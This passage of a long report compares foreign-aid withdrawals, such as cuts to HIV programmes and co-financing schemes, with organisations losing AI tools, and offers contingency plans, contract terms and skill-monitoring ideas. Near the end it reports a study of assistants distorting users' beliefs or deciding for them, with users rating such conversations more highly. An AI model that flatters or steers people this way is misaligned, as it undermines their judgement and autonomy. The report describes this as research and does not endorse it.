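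Clinics' own stocks also helped, as India's reserves of condoms and medicines were meant to do. *Effects of Stop-Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention* (Saito, Farahani and colleagues, 2025) followed 165 clinics in four countries week by week. HIV tests in Zambia fell by 30% during the stoppage and were 35% below normal after work resumed, while tests in South Sudan barely changed.

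The South Sudanese clinics had stocked up because they feared unrest around an election, and the stock worked just as well when support suddenly ended. They also didn't depend on USAID-funded outreach teams to send them patients, as the clinics in the other three countries did. The clinics were not a random sample, so the contrast between countries is only suggestive.

Staff and governments filled some of the gaps. In East Africa, many health workers carried on as volunteers, and several governments moved staff and put treatment ahead of other work. Such goodwill is hard to rely on and doesn't last, as the Kenyan health workers in the Tufts study had already found.

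Permission to restart did not by itself bring services back. Aid organisations told researchers that approvals were slow and that they feared spending money they might never get back. Of the sites in Brazier's survey that had disrupted services, only 14% had fully recovered by mid-2025.

The services that kept running had supplies in stock, a second source of money, or patients who would complain if the service stopped. Efforts to find new patients had none of these, and people who don't know they have HIV won't complain when the testing van stops coming.

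### Observed disruption and modelled deaths

The figures above are counts of tests, patients and staff, but the figures for deaths come from models that make assumptions about who lost treatment and what happens to people who lose it. Brazier and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025. Honermann and colleagues cite an estimate of 60,000 to 74,000 extra HIV deaths in seven African countries from a 90-day freeze.

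Some early estimates now look too high. In a foreword to *Analyzing USAID Program Disruptions* (Godbole, 2025), Charles Kenny revisits his calculation that the cuts could lead to 200,000 deaths a year. Godbole found that the government had cancelled about 65% of USAID's PEPFAR contracts, but that these made up only 24% of the planned budget. The cancelled contracts had supported about 2.3 million people on treatment. Kenny thinks a death rate that high is unlikely in the short term, even if nobody had stepped in to help those people.

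Many people could have died even where treatment numbers held steady, because those numbers leave out people who were never diagnosed and some of the harm will take years to appear. The harm also depends heavily on how long the disruption lasts. *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia* projects about 33,000 extra deaths by 2060 if services return within three months, and 1.6 million if they never do. The accuracy of both projections depends on how well the model's assumptions about the disruption match events.

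### How people lose AI suddenly

Technical faults are the most familiar cause of a sudden loss of AI support, and the outages usually last hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude. The two chatbots belong to rival companies, but a customer who paid for both could still have lost access to both.

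A government can also block a service. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI shut Italian users out for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block rose.

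Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more programmers and had a different result. Less experienced users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first finding therefore looks fragile. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few people probably depended on it as heavily as many do now.

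In the most recent case, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A firm that had planned only for an outage of a few hours would not have been prepared for the 19-day withdrawal.

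Liu's trials tested a sudden loss of support on a small scale by taking away people's AI assistant without warning. Each session was short and the problems were easy, so the results can't be used to predict what would happen to a professional who lost an assistant after years of daily use.

### A contingency procedure

The steps below are inferences from the aid cases and simple arithmetic, and no trial has tested them. The example is a hospital pharmacy that uses AI for several jobs, and all its figures are invented.

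The pharmacy should **list its critical tasks**, including those that others do for it, because KwaZulu-Natal's clinics suffered even where they received no American money themselves. If an outside laboratory uses AI to read the pharmacy's samples, the pharmacy depends on that AI too. The list should also include work that nobody is waiting for, such as looking for unexpected side effects. This work is the equivalent of HIV testing, and staff will drop it first.

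**Each task needs a limit on how long it can go without AI.** For routine prescriptions, that limit depends on how quickly a backlog grows and how quickly staff can clear it. Suppose 60 prescriptions arrive each hour, and five pharmacists can together check 75 an hour with AI but only 40 by hand. They check urgent prescriptions first.

backlog from each hour without AI = 60 − 40 = 20 prescriptions

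time to clear it once the AI is back = 20/(75 − 60) = 1⅓ hours

Each hour without AI therefore leaves the pharmacy behind schedule for a total of 2⅓ hours. If it can accept being behind for two ten-hour working days, the longest it can go without AI is 20 ÷ 2⅓, or about 8.6 working hours.

If the pharmacists are out of practice and manage only 6 prescriptions an hour by hand, the same calculation gives a shorter gap of 6.7 hours.

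**A substitute should be ready before the gap runs out.** A 19-day withdrawal is far longer than the 8.6-hour gap, so the pharmacy would need another AI or enough people to keep up by hand. If pharmacists fill 8 prescriptions an hour each, keeping up by hand would take eight of them instead of five.

| Task | Longest tolerable gap | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Checking urgent prescriptions | Minutes | Pharmacists already on duty |
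| Checking routine prescriptions | About 8 working hours | A second AI, or three more pharmacists |
| Ordering stock | Three days | A standing order prepared in advance |
| Looking for unexpected side effects | One week | A pharmacist who reviews a sample of records |
| Writing the staff newsletter | Several weeks | None |

The standing order works like a six-month supply of pills. The pharmacy produces the order while the AI is working, so nobody needs the AI during the gap. Printed dose tables and template letters could serve the same purpose if somebody keeps them up to date.

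**Rehearsing without the tool.** The figure of 8 prescriptions an hour is a guess until the pharmacists try working without the AI. The first rehearsal should be on a quiet day, with extra staff and the AI still available for anything dangerous. Later ones can come at short notice. Rehearsals can also reveal problems such as a password that only one person knows or a form that exists only inside the AI system. Rehearsals held often enough also serve as practice.

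The pharmacy should rehearse losing support, whatever the cause. South Sudan's clinics had prepared for a different emergency from the one that came, and their preparations still worked.

**The plan should name the person who decides to switch.** Otherwise, staff may spend the first hours waiting for the service to return. The plan could make the senior pharmacist on duty responsible for switching after 20 minutes without service. She needs a deputy and the authority to call in extra staff without budget approval, since some aid organisations stayed idle even after they had permission to work because they feared they wouldn't be repaid.

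She also decides when to switch back. It may be sensible to wait until the AI has worked for an hour and passed a few test cases, because a service that has just recovered can fail again.

### When a second AI supplier is enough

A second supplier is usually the cheapest protection against trouble at one company, such as an outage, a steep price rise or a closed account. It has to be ready to use, so the pharmacy would need to have already signed the contract, cleared the system for patients' records and tested it on its own prescriptions.

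The benefit of a second supplier depends on how often both suppliers fail together. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, they are down together for about nine hours a year. A buyer should therefore ask whether the two suppliers use the same data centres and network companies, and whether they are subject to the same government.

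| What goes wrong | Second supplier | AI model on the firm's own computers | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's service fails | Works | Works | Work |
| A government orders one company to withdraw a model | Works, unless the order spreads | Usually works | Work |
| A network fault affects many companies | May fail | Works | Work |
| The law forbids AI for this task | Fails | Fails | Work |
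| Nobody can tell whether the AI is right | Doesn't solve it | Doesn't solve it | Work, if they have kept the skill |

A firm can download some AI models and run them itself, which protects the firm from a provider's decisions. Such a model may be weaker than the one it replaces, and the firm needs computers to run it and someone to maintain them.

Human skill is necessary when a task can't wait and a single cause could plausibly disable every AI the firm has, as with urgent prescriptions. It is also necessary when somebody has to judge the work of a substitute AI, because staff will be unfamiliar with the new system and its mistakes will be different, possibly on a day when they are already behind. A second AI supplier doesn't make a pharmacist safer if the pharmacist can no longer spot a dangerous dose.

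For most other work, having a second supplier or accepting a delay will be enough. If a task can wait three weeks, even the June 2026 withdrawal would have been only an inconvenience.

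## Paying for the exit and holding providers to it

Recipients have a reason to put off preparing to manage without help, because preparing takes time and money now and the effort is wasted if the help never stops. Donors also have a reason to keep helping, since people may suffer if they leave. Even a sound exit plan can fail because neither side wants it enough.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

*The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay by the economist James Buchanan that was republished in a journal in 2025, treats this problem as a game. A donor decides whether to help, and a recipient decides how hard to work at managing alone. In the table, each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the donor's rank first.

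| | Recipient makes an effort | Recipient makes little effort |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Donor doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The donor does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. It gets 4 instead of 2 in the first column and 3 instead of 1 in the second. The recipient knows it can count on this help, so it prefers to make little effort, which gives it 4 instead of 3.

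A donor who helped only recipients that tried would do better. The recipient would then get a payoff of 3 for making the effort and 1 for not making it, and so would make the effort. But the threat to withhold help is hard to believe, because a donor who carries it out drops from 3 to 1. Buchanan thought donors needed "strategic courage", the willingness to accept that loss now to change what recipients expect later.

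In 2001 Elinor Ostrom and colleagues applied Buchanan's game to foreign aid, according to Philanthropy Daily. It is less certain how often real recipients behave this way. ProMarket considers the problem common but acknowledges that the evidence is "not always clear". The donor's behaviour in the game is easier to recognise. In Kenya, the deworming charity went back to free treatment after most families refused to pay, although nothing suggests the families had expected this.

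**The argument fails when a recipient is willing to pay but can't afford to.** A government with no money to spare can't choose the first column, so withdrawing help moves both sides from the top right of the table to the bottom right, and nobody gains. The Center for Global Development contrasts Malawi with South Africa, which already paid for most of its HIV treatment and spent $570 per person a year on health. It considers a full transition unrealistic in the short term for poor or fragile states.

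### How Gavi raises a country's share

Co-financing is a way of asking for effort without threatening to leave at once. The recipient pays a share of a programme's cost, and the share rises over time. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, links the share to national income. Under the rules it applied in 2025:

1. A low-income country pays 20 cents per dose, whatever the vaccine costs.
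2. Once the country's income passes the World Bank's low-income line, its share of the cost grows by 15% a year.
3. Once its average income over three years passes a second threshold, about $1,800 per person in 2025, it has eight years in which its share rises to 100%.
4. After that it pays for its own vaccines.

The 15% in the second step is a percentage of the existing share, so the early increases are small. Suppose a country is paying 10% of the cost when it enters that step. Nine years later it pays

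10% × 1.15⁹ ≈ 35%

If the country's income then passes the second threshold, it takes on the remaining 65 percentage points over eight years, or about 8 points a year. If vaccines cost $20 million a year, its annual bill rises by $5 million over the first nine years and by $13 million over the next eight. The faster increase comes when the country is richer, and the finance ministry can foresee it years ahead.

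By 2025 nearly 20 countries had left Gavi's support. Most kept buying the vaccines, and Indonesia later became a donor to Gavi. But in Angola, fewer children got their basic vaccines in the years after it left, though the pandemic and the country's economic trouble may explain part of that fall. Gavi has since lengthened the final phase of support from five years to eight and begun offering limited help to former recipients whose vaccination programs are weakening.

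This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that co-financing caused the success. Countries leave Gavi because they have grown richer, and richer countries would probably have bought more vaccines anyway. Paying for vaccines also doesn't guarantee that nurses reach the children who need them.

### The American health agreements

The United States is now trying a much faster version. After the 2025 freeze and the closure of USAID, the State Department began signing health agreements with individual governments, starting with Kenya in December 2025. Most run for five years. By 8 October 2026 the department had signed 36, with more than $16.1 billion in American money and $11.1 billion from the recipients, according to a press release carried by allAfrica, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026).

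Under Zambia's agreement, the United States plans to spend $1.52 billion and Zambia promises $975 million in new funding. Zambia will gradually take over buying medicines and move health workers paid by the United States into its civil service.

The State Department argues that American aid had no working exit. Its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) describes a "culture of dependency" and blames contractors whose incentives encourage them to "self-perpetuate". Three administrations had planned to hand programmes over to local owners, yet recipient governments still covered only 30% to 40% of the cost of the 23 largest programmes, about the same share as five years earlier.

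The strategy also argues that governments could run these programmes for less. About $1.6 billion of PEPFAR's $4.7 billion budget for individual countries went on medical supplies and frontline health workers. The strategy puts that share at about 40%, though its own figures give 34%. It also reports that moving HIV services from contractors to provincial governments in four Zambian provinces cut the cost per person with HIV by 44% while treatment results improved.

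The department chose that example itself and gives no comparison with other provinces. Some of the money it wants to cut also paid for training and supervision. Kenya's volunteer health workers did less after they lost similar support, so not all of the money was wasted.

The United States promised that in the 2026 fiscal year it would keep paying in full for the supplies and frontline workers it already supported. After that, its share falls at a pace that depends on each recipient country's income. Under the agreement, it may withhold money from a country that misses its payments or health targets, an example of what Buchanan called strategic courage.

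*Analysis of U.S. and Global Fund Funding Reductions in MOU Countries* (2026), by the American health research group KFF, estimates that under the agreements, American funding for 29 countries will fall from $11.3 billion in 2024–2026 to $8 billion in 2027–2029. The Global Fund is cutting its support to the same countries by 15%.

The campaign group Public Citizen sued the department to obtain the texts of the agreements, and published an analysis with the charity Partners In Health. *Trump Administration Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (Whiteman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that yearly American funding to 18 countries would be 59% lower by 2030 than before 2025, and 97% lower in Rwanda. In 11 of the 18, new money from national governments would not make up for the cut. The United States will stop paying community health workers in Burundi, and Burundi's government has no plan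 to take them on.

| | Gavi | American health agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the country's share | A formula based on national income | Negotiation with each country |
| Time allowed | Eight years after passing the income threshold | Three to five years |
| If an outside shock hits | Some flexibility | Could trigger a further cut |

The last row draws on the Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand*, which warns that a country could lose American money if a currency collapse made it miss its own payment. Under the published texts, countries are also expected to meet every target to receive full payment, so a country that met nine out of ten could still be penalised.

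Whiteman and colleagues found that Kenya and Ethiopia lose $1 of American money for every $1 they underpay, while Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire lose $2. If Uganda paid $10 million too little, the United States could withhold $20 million, leaving health services $30 million short. Such a penalty might persuade a finance ministry that could pay but would rather not, but if the ministry doesn't have the money, patients bear most of the penalty.

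Other conditions are unrelated to a country's ability to pay. Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia agreed to supply "any data" the United States requests to monitor compliance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026). Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms, mainly over demands for sensitive health data, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*.

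### Whether the countries can pay

In *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements* (September 2026), Charles Kenny says the strategy is heading in the right direction and agrees that countries should pay for their own health services as far as they can. But he thinks the agreements overestimate how much they can pay, especially in the poorest countries and in the short term. He describes many of the agreements as contracts signed under "financial duress" by governments that can't credibly commit to the terms. If a government can't keep lifesaving services going, he wants the United States to do so with other money that Congress has already approved.

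Forecasts of health spending support him for some countries. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* compared the pledges in 20 agreements with independent projections of government spending. Cameroon, Liberia, Malawi, Nigeria, South Sudan and Uganda promised more growth than projected. Kenya, Ethiopia, Mozambique and three others promised slightly less, so their plans look more achievable.

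Even a small share of the cost can be too much for a recipient country. Malawi is due to pay less than a quarter of its package, but the amount it has promised still outpaces its projected health budget.

Countries must also meet co-financing requirements from several donors at once. Whiteman and colleagues calculate that the yearly requirements of the United States, the Global Fund and Gavi together equal 44% of the Ugandan government's 2026 health budget. Uganda may already spend some of this money, so the extra burden could be smaller. In December 2026, KFF's *Assessing Co-Financing Requirements in the America First Global Health Strategy MOU Countries* found that adding the American requirement to the Global Fund's significantly increased what countries had to pay.

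The State Department may turn out to be more flexible than the texts of the agreements. Smart reports in *State Department lays out a new global health arrangement in Rio* that Jeff Graham, the official in charge, said some countries might need seven, ten or even fifteen years. Because the agreements aren't binding, it is easier to extend them, but also easier for the United States to pay less than it planned. The Center for Global Development found that only Nigeria's text had a provision that might apply if the United States failed to pay.

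After the freeze, few governments can doubt that the United States is willing to stop paying, but they have more reason to doubt that it will keep paying if they do their part. A health ministry can't safely hire nurses with money that may not arrive. As of mid-November 2026, the detailed plans for carrying out the agreements were still not public, and it is too early to know whether services will last.

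### Moldova's public insurer

Moldova found domestic funding for the kind of work that collapsed in Romania. Buzovici's *Navigating post Global Fund sustainability* describes how the Global Fund reduced its support gradually while the government built the transition into its national HIV programme. The public health insurer, CNAM, began to pay for prevention and harm reduction, including services for people who inject drugs. The state budget pays for HIV medicines, methadone and testing, and some local councils fund prevention.

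Moldova also developed a way for public bodies to hire charities, which often reach people who avoid government clinics. Without a legal means of paying charities, even a willing ministry can't fund them.

Moldova's exit isn't complete. The Global Fund still pays for psychological and community support, which remains underfunded. Charities have to renew their contracts every year, so they can't be sure of keeping their staff. Buzovici works for a Moldovan organisation and gives no figures for how many people the services reach, so the case shows that a public insurer can take on this work but not how well it performs.

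An employer could apply the principle by paying for practice without AI from its ordinary training budget. If the money comes from a special project on AI skills, the practice may end when the project does.

### A company paid for continued use

An AI company usually earns less when its customers need it less, so it is more like the contractors the State Department complains about than like a donor. In Buchanan's table, a company would probably swap the donor's top two ranks, because a customer who makes little effort of their own will keep buying help. The company would then face no dilemma, because it would be content with the outcome that frustrates the donor.

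An employer's position is closer to the donor's. Suppose a manager wants her staff to review some contracts without AI every Thursday but allows AI whenever a deadline is near. The staff soon learn that running late gets them the AI back, so they have less reason to become faster on their own.

How a company charges also affects its incentives. If it charges for each request, it earns more when people ask more often. If it charges a flat monthly fee, extra requests use up computing power, and it benefits mainly from keeping people subscribed. Neither arrangement gives it a direct reason to help people stop needing its product, though it could win customers by showing that the product teaches them something.

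Two leading companies have written policies on reliance. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would "endorse" it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but Claude should help her differently if she has said she wants to improve.

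This rule respects people's choices, but it works only if they know what they lose by relying on AI. The Turkish students who used a plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they might well have endorsed their reliance on it. Most people also never tell an assistant which skills they want to keep.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says less about skill. The October 2025 version added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. The Spec also tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

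Evidence that models follow such policies is limited. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants from several companies support human agency, including whether they encourage learning. Support was low to moderate overall, and Anthropic's models did best on average. Newer models may behave differently.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting people's beliefs or making decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company that trains its models to please people could make the problem worse. Neither study measured whether anyone lost a skill.

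According to the State Department's strategy, aid contractors had repeatedly promised to hand over their work but made little progress. AI buyers who care about their staff's skills have a similar reason to write a provider's promises into the contract and check the results.

### Exit plans that European law requires

Some firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service they buy that supports a critical or important function. An AI system that helps decide who gets a loan could fall under this rule.

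The firm must consider what it would do if the supplier failed, the service got worse or the contract ended. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back into the firm. It must write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves.

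These duties resemble a good phase-over. Avahan's sites might have avoided some of their shortages in 2009 if the foundation had been required to keep supplying them until government deliveries began.

But the law protects the continuity of the service, and a service can continue even if no one keeps the skill to do the work themselves. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. It signs a contract with a second AI company, moves its data across in a test and finds that customers notice no difference. The bank may have a good exit plan even if none of its loan officers could still judge an application without AI. Bringing the service back into the firm might only mean running the software on the bank's own computers.

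To protect human judgement as well, a bank could add a test to the same exercise. While the data moves, a few loan officers could assess 50 old applications without AI, and the bank could compare their decisions with its repayment records. Those records cover only the loans it granted, so it would need another way to judge the officers' decisions on applications it had rejected.

### Terms a buyer could ask for

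A contract can remove some obstacles to working without AI. The terms suggested below draw on the aid cases, the AI trials and the European rules, but no study has tested them as a set.

| Contract term | What it would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum purchase | Lets staff use less AI without the firm paying for unused help | The provider's interest in continued use |
| Settings for "off" and "hints only" that the buyer controls | Lets the firm schedule practice and stops staff from overriding it | AI trials |
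| Records of which tasks each team hands over | Shows where reliance is growing | Aid: regular assessment of exit plans |
| Six months' notice before a price rise or the withdrawal of a model | Gives the firm time to prepare | European law; Avahan's later rounds |
| Return of the firm's data and instructions in a usable form | Makes it easier to switch | European law |
| Compensation if the provider breaks these terms | Binds both sides | The one-sided American agreements |

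The records should cover teams rather than individuals, or staff may hide their use of AI. A provider can't keep a promise of six months' notice if a government orders it to withdraw a model, as happened in June 2026, but the contract can at least specify who gets a refund.

**Better prices from the provider won't cover the staff time that practice takes.** Suppose a law firm's AI reviews 10,000 contracts a month for 10 cents each, and the firm decides that its staff will review 600 of them unaided. If the provider requires no minimum purchase, the firm saves $60 a month. But if each contract takes half an hour longer by hand, the firm has to find 300 more hours of staff time a month, whatever the provider agrees to.

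The firm could raise its contribution in steps, as Gavi does, and link each step to what people can manage. A junior lawyer might start with one contract in 20 and go up to two only after she passes a test and the firm reduces her other work to make room. Unlike a Gavi country, she never has to reach 100%. She only needs enough practice to maintain the level of skill the firm has chosen.

The firm could also pay the provider partly for results, such as staff doing better on tests taken without AI. This would give the provider a reason to teach, but also a reason to push for easy tests or coach staff on the questions, so the firm should set the tests itself. It should also expect a higher price, because the provider would be taking responsibility for results it only partly controls.

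Small firms and individuals rarely get to negotiate, so large employers, professional bodies and groups of buyers are more likely to win these terms. The best time to ask is before staff depend on the product, while the buyer can still turn it down.

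## Checking whether ability lasts after the handover

After help ends, someone has to check whether the work is still going well, and relying on a single measure can lead to the wrong conclusion. This problem arose in two evaluations of the withdrawal of HIV support from parts of Uganda and Kenya, years before the 2025 freeze.

### What Uganda's clinics reported and what their records showed

In 2015 PEPFAR decided to concentrate its money where HIV was most common. In Uganda it planned to stop supporting 734 health facilities, 29% of its total, by 2017. Each facility either had few HIV patients or was in one of ten districts with little HIV. The facilities would lose supervision, training, some salaries and money for taking HIV tests and follow-up care to people outside the clinic.

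For *The impact of PEPFAR transition on HIV service delivery at health facilities* (2019), Wilhelm, Qiu and colleagues surveyed 206 facilities that reported losing PEPFAR support and 20 that reported keeping it. At the time of the survey, half of the first group had been without support for at least nine months.

| Measure | Lost support | Kept support |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who said access to HIV care had got worse | 43.5% | 3.1% |
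| Managers who said the quality of care had got worse | 35.6% | 0% |
| Facilities that stopped doing outreach | 51.6% | 4.1% |
| Change in HIV tests, per month | −2.6% | −1.2% |
| Change in patients on treatment, per quarter | +4.5% | −1.4% |

The first three rows suggest that the exit did serious damage. The last two come from government records after October 2016. Wilhelm and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these later figures and each group's earlier trend.

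That result is weak evidence that nothing happened. For treatment, only 11 of the facilities that kept support had usable records. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of losing support ran from −1.0% to +13.7% a quarter. Over a year that compounds to

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 and 1.137⁴ ≈ 1.67

so the number of patients could have ended up anywhere from 4% lower to 67% higher than if the facilities had kept support. For HIV tests, the same calculation gives a range from about 60% fewer to 66% more.

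A larger analysis of 989 facilities found that testing grew faster where PEPFAR planned to leave. But PEPFAR had chosen many of those facilities because their numbers were low, and unusually low numbers tend to rise anyway. PEPFAR's plans matched the surveyed facilities' reports only 54% of the time. Some facilities that said they had lost support were waiting 9 to 12 months for a new contractor.

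Treatment may also have held up because PEPFAR kept supporting the national systems for medicines, laboratories and data, so the clinics that lost help with their work didn't have to find a new source of medicines. They heard about the exit three months ahead on average, which gave most of them little time to prepare, and only 40% had a plan for coping.

The managers may have exaggerated in the hope of getting the money back, but they may also have noticed things that the records leave out. In *The impact of loss of PEPFAR support on HIV services*, Zakumumpa, Paina and colleagues (2021) studied six Ugandan facilities in depth, five of which had lost support. Testing and treatment continued, but some facilities stopped running separate clinics for children, giving food to patients or paying "mentor mothers", women with HIV who helped others keep taking their medicine and looked for patients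 who had stopped coming. When a clinic loses its mentor mothers, its patient numbers don't change immediately, and the effect may take months to appear in its records.

### The Kenyan evaluation

PEPFAR withdrew from over 400 facilities in north-eastern Kenya under the same policy. *Effects of transition on HIV and non-HIV services and health systems* (Rodríguez, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) had a better comparison group. It compared 136 facilities that had lost support with 57 that had kept it. Managers reported worse access at 35.3% of the facilities that had lost support and 12.5% of those that had kept it, and worse quality at 27.9% and 5.4% respectively. Eight facilities stopped providing HIV treatment, all of which had lost support.

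Outreach ended at 39% of the facilities that lost support and at 36% of those that kept it. Without a comparison group, an evaluator would probably have attributed the entire 39% to the loss of support.

The patient records were also hard to interpret, because of strikes and returning aid. Doctors went on strike from December 2016 to March 2017, and nurses from June to November. The contractor that had left saw signs that HIV services were declining, and in mid-2017 it returned to eight busy facilities with what people called a "rescue package", which included supplies, phone cards for tracing patients and 11 testing counsellors. HIV testing then surged, but that is little evidence of how the clinics would have managed alone. Anyone measuring unaided ability needs to record when help came back.

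### What people reported five years later

Wilhelm's records stop in December 2017. For *The impact of shifts in PEPFAR funding policy on HIV services* (2024), Zakumumpa, Paina and colleagues returned in 2022 to two districts in eastern Uganda that had lost PEPFAR support. Clinic managers described steep cuts in HIV spending between 2018 and 2020. They said more patients had dropped out of care, fewer had the virus under control, and reports of deaths had increased. The districts had also fallen behind the rest of the country in adopting new treatment guidelines. PEPFAR resumed its support in October 2020, with strict targets.

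This evidence comes from interviews, and people may remember the years without support as worse than they were. Some district officials point out that HIV prevalence was below 1% in 2015 and 2.2% in a later national survey. Those figures don't show that the exit spread HIV, because they seem to come from different sources and prevalence also rises when treatment keeps people alive. Still, the reported decline came mostly after the first evaluation had finished collecting data, so a check in the first year can miss a slow loss.

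### Longer records from water points

Rural water supplies have a longer record. *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) estimated that 175,000 of sub-Saharan Africa's 680,000 handpumps, or 26%, were not working in 2015.

Andres, Chellaraj and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Why Are So Many Water Points in Nigeria Non-Functional?* that 27% of Nigeria's water points fail within a year of construction and nearly 40% after eight to ten years. In *Rural Water Point Functionality*, Murray reports lower failure rates for charity programmes in nine countries, where 92% of water points less than a year old were working, compared with 79% of older ones. Bad siting or construction can ruin a pump within months, while wear takes years, so an evaluator needs to visit soon after construction and again years later.

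A pump that produces some water on the day of the visit may still provide poor service. Researchers in the UPGro programme also tested boreholes for yield, reliability and water safety. *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that only 28% passed in Ethiopia, 41% in Malawi and 18% in Uganda.

How long a pump stays broken also matters. A pump that breaks once a year and takes 90 days to repair is out of action for as many days as one that breaks six times and takes 15 days each time. BGS's *New research could help provide a more reliable water supply for millions* (2026) describes a study in the same three countries. Physical conditions, such as the water level and the state of the pump, mostly determined whether a pump failed, while social conditions, such as access to money and spare parts, mostly determined how long it stayed broken. The owners of the pump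 that takes 90 days to repair may therefore need a mechanic they can afford, while the owners of the pump that breaks six times a year may need a better pump.

USAID commissioned six evaluations of water and sanitation programmes 3 to 10 years after they closed. USAID's *Ex-Post Evaluation* summary concludes that community groups did not keep rural water services going in the long term, whatever training they had received. Helping water utilities and other providers with business planning and financial management had more lasting results.

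Savings groups again did better. The consultancy Itad returned to a Ugandan programme 19 months after it ended and found the local agents in its sample reported 56% more groups than at the end of the programme. The groups were still paying the agents, though irregularly, and half the agents' networks were still working to some extent.

### Why late evaluations are rare, and who is missing from them

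According to AEA365, an evaluators' blog, fewer than 1% of projects funded by governments and international charities are evaluated years after they close, though Japan's aid agency is an exception, with more than 2,500 such evaluations. Valuing Voices' *Grow the .002% of all global development projects that are evaluated* describes a search through more than 900 USAID documents labelled as post-project studies, of which only 12 were evaluations with fieldwork after the project had ended. Valuing Voices campaigns for more of these evaluations, so it has an interest in showing how scarce they are.

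A donor that has left has little money for a return visit and little power to obtain records. *Monitoring and Evaluating the Transition of Large-Scale Programs in Global Health* (Bao, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) therefore advises donors to set money aside and agree on access to data before they leave. It also recommends collecting baseline figures early and using evaluators whom both sides consider independent.

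The few evaluations that exist may not be typical. Valuing Voices' *Building the Evidence Base for Post Project Evaluation* notes that funders sometimes pay for an evaluation to promote a success.

Survivor bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Of the 15 Ugandan facilities that Wilhelm's team tried to survey but couldn't, nine had closed permanently. They may have closed for reasons unrelated to PEPFAR, but a survey of open clinics can't measure what patients of the closed ones lost. Foster and colleagues warn that surveys also miss pumps that villagers have dismantled or forgotten. Suppose a charity installed 100 pumps, villagers dismantled 20, and 20 of the remaining 80 are broken. A surveyor who counts only the pumps still standing will report that 25% have failed, when the true figure is 40%.

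An employer could make the same mistake by testing only the staff who still turn up for unaided practice. It should keep a list of everyone who started, and report how many left, moved to other work or skipped the test, as well as the scores of those who took it.

### How unused skills fade and what refreshers do

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of 53 articles on skill loss. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. Physical skills declined less than mental ones.

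Aviation researchers found a similar difference. In a study reported in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues varied how much automation 16 airline pilots could use in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

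The study was small and did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how quickly their skills faded. If the pattern carries over to AI, a test of whether lawyers can still write a good clause might not detect that they have become worse at noticing a missing one.

Studies of AI users provide much less evidence about how skills fade. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether skills fade at all, and the month-long study of people judging news items had no group without AI. No published trial appears to have tested how often AI users need a refresher.

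The best evidence on timing comes from a different skill, cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In a trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every 3, 6 and 12 months. But only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, compared with 46 to 48 for each of the others. If the less committed people dropped out, the results made monthly practice look better than it was.

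Nobody knows whether reviewing contracts needs practice as often as CPR, which is a short physical routine. An employer can find out by giving some staff monthly refreshers and others quarterly ones, then comparing how the two groups score without AI a year later.

### A monitoring schedule

Suppose each of the 40 junior lawyers in the law firm example now has an hour a week for unaided practice. They found an average of 70% of planted errors when their training ended. The schedule below uses invented figures, and nobody has tested it.

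| When | What the firm measures | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|
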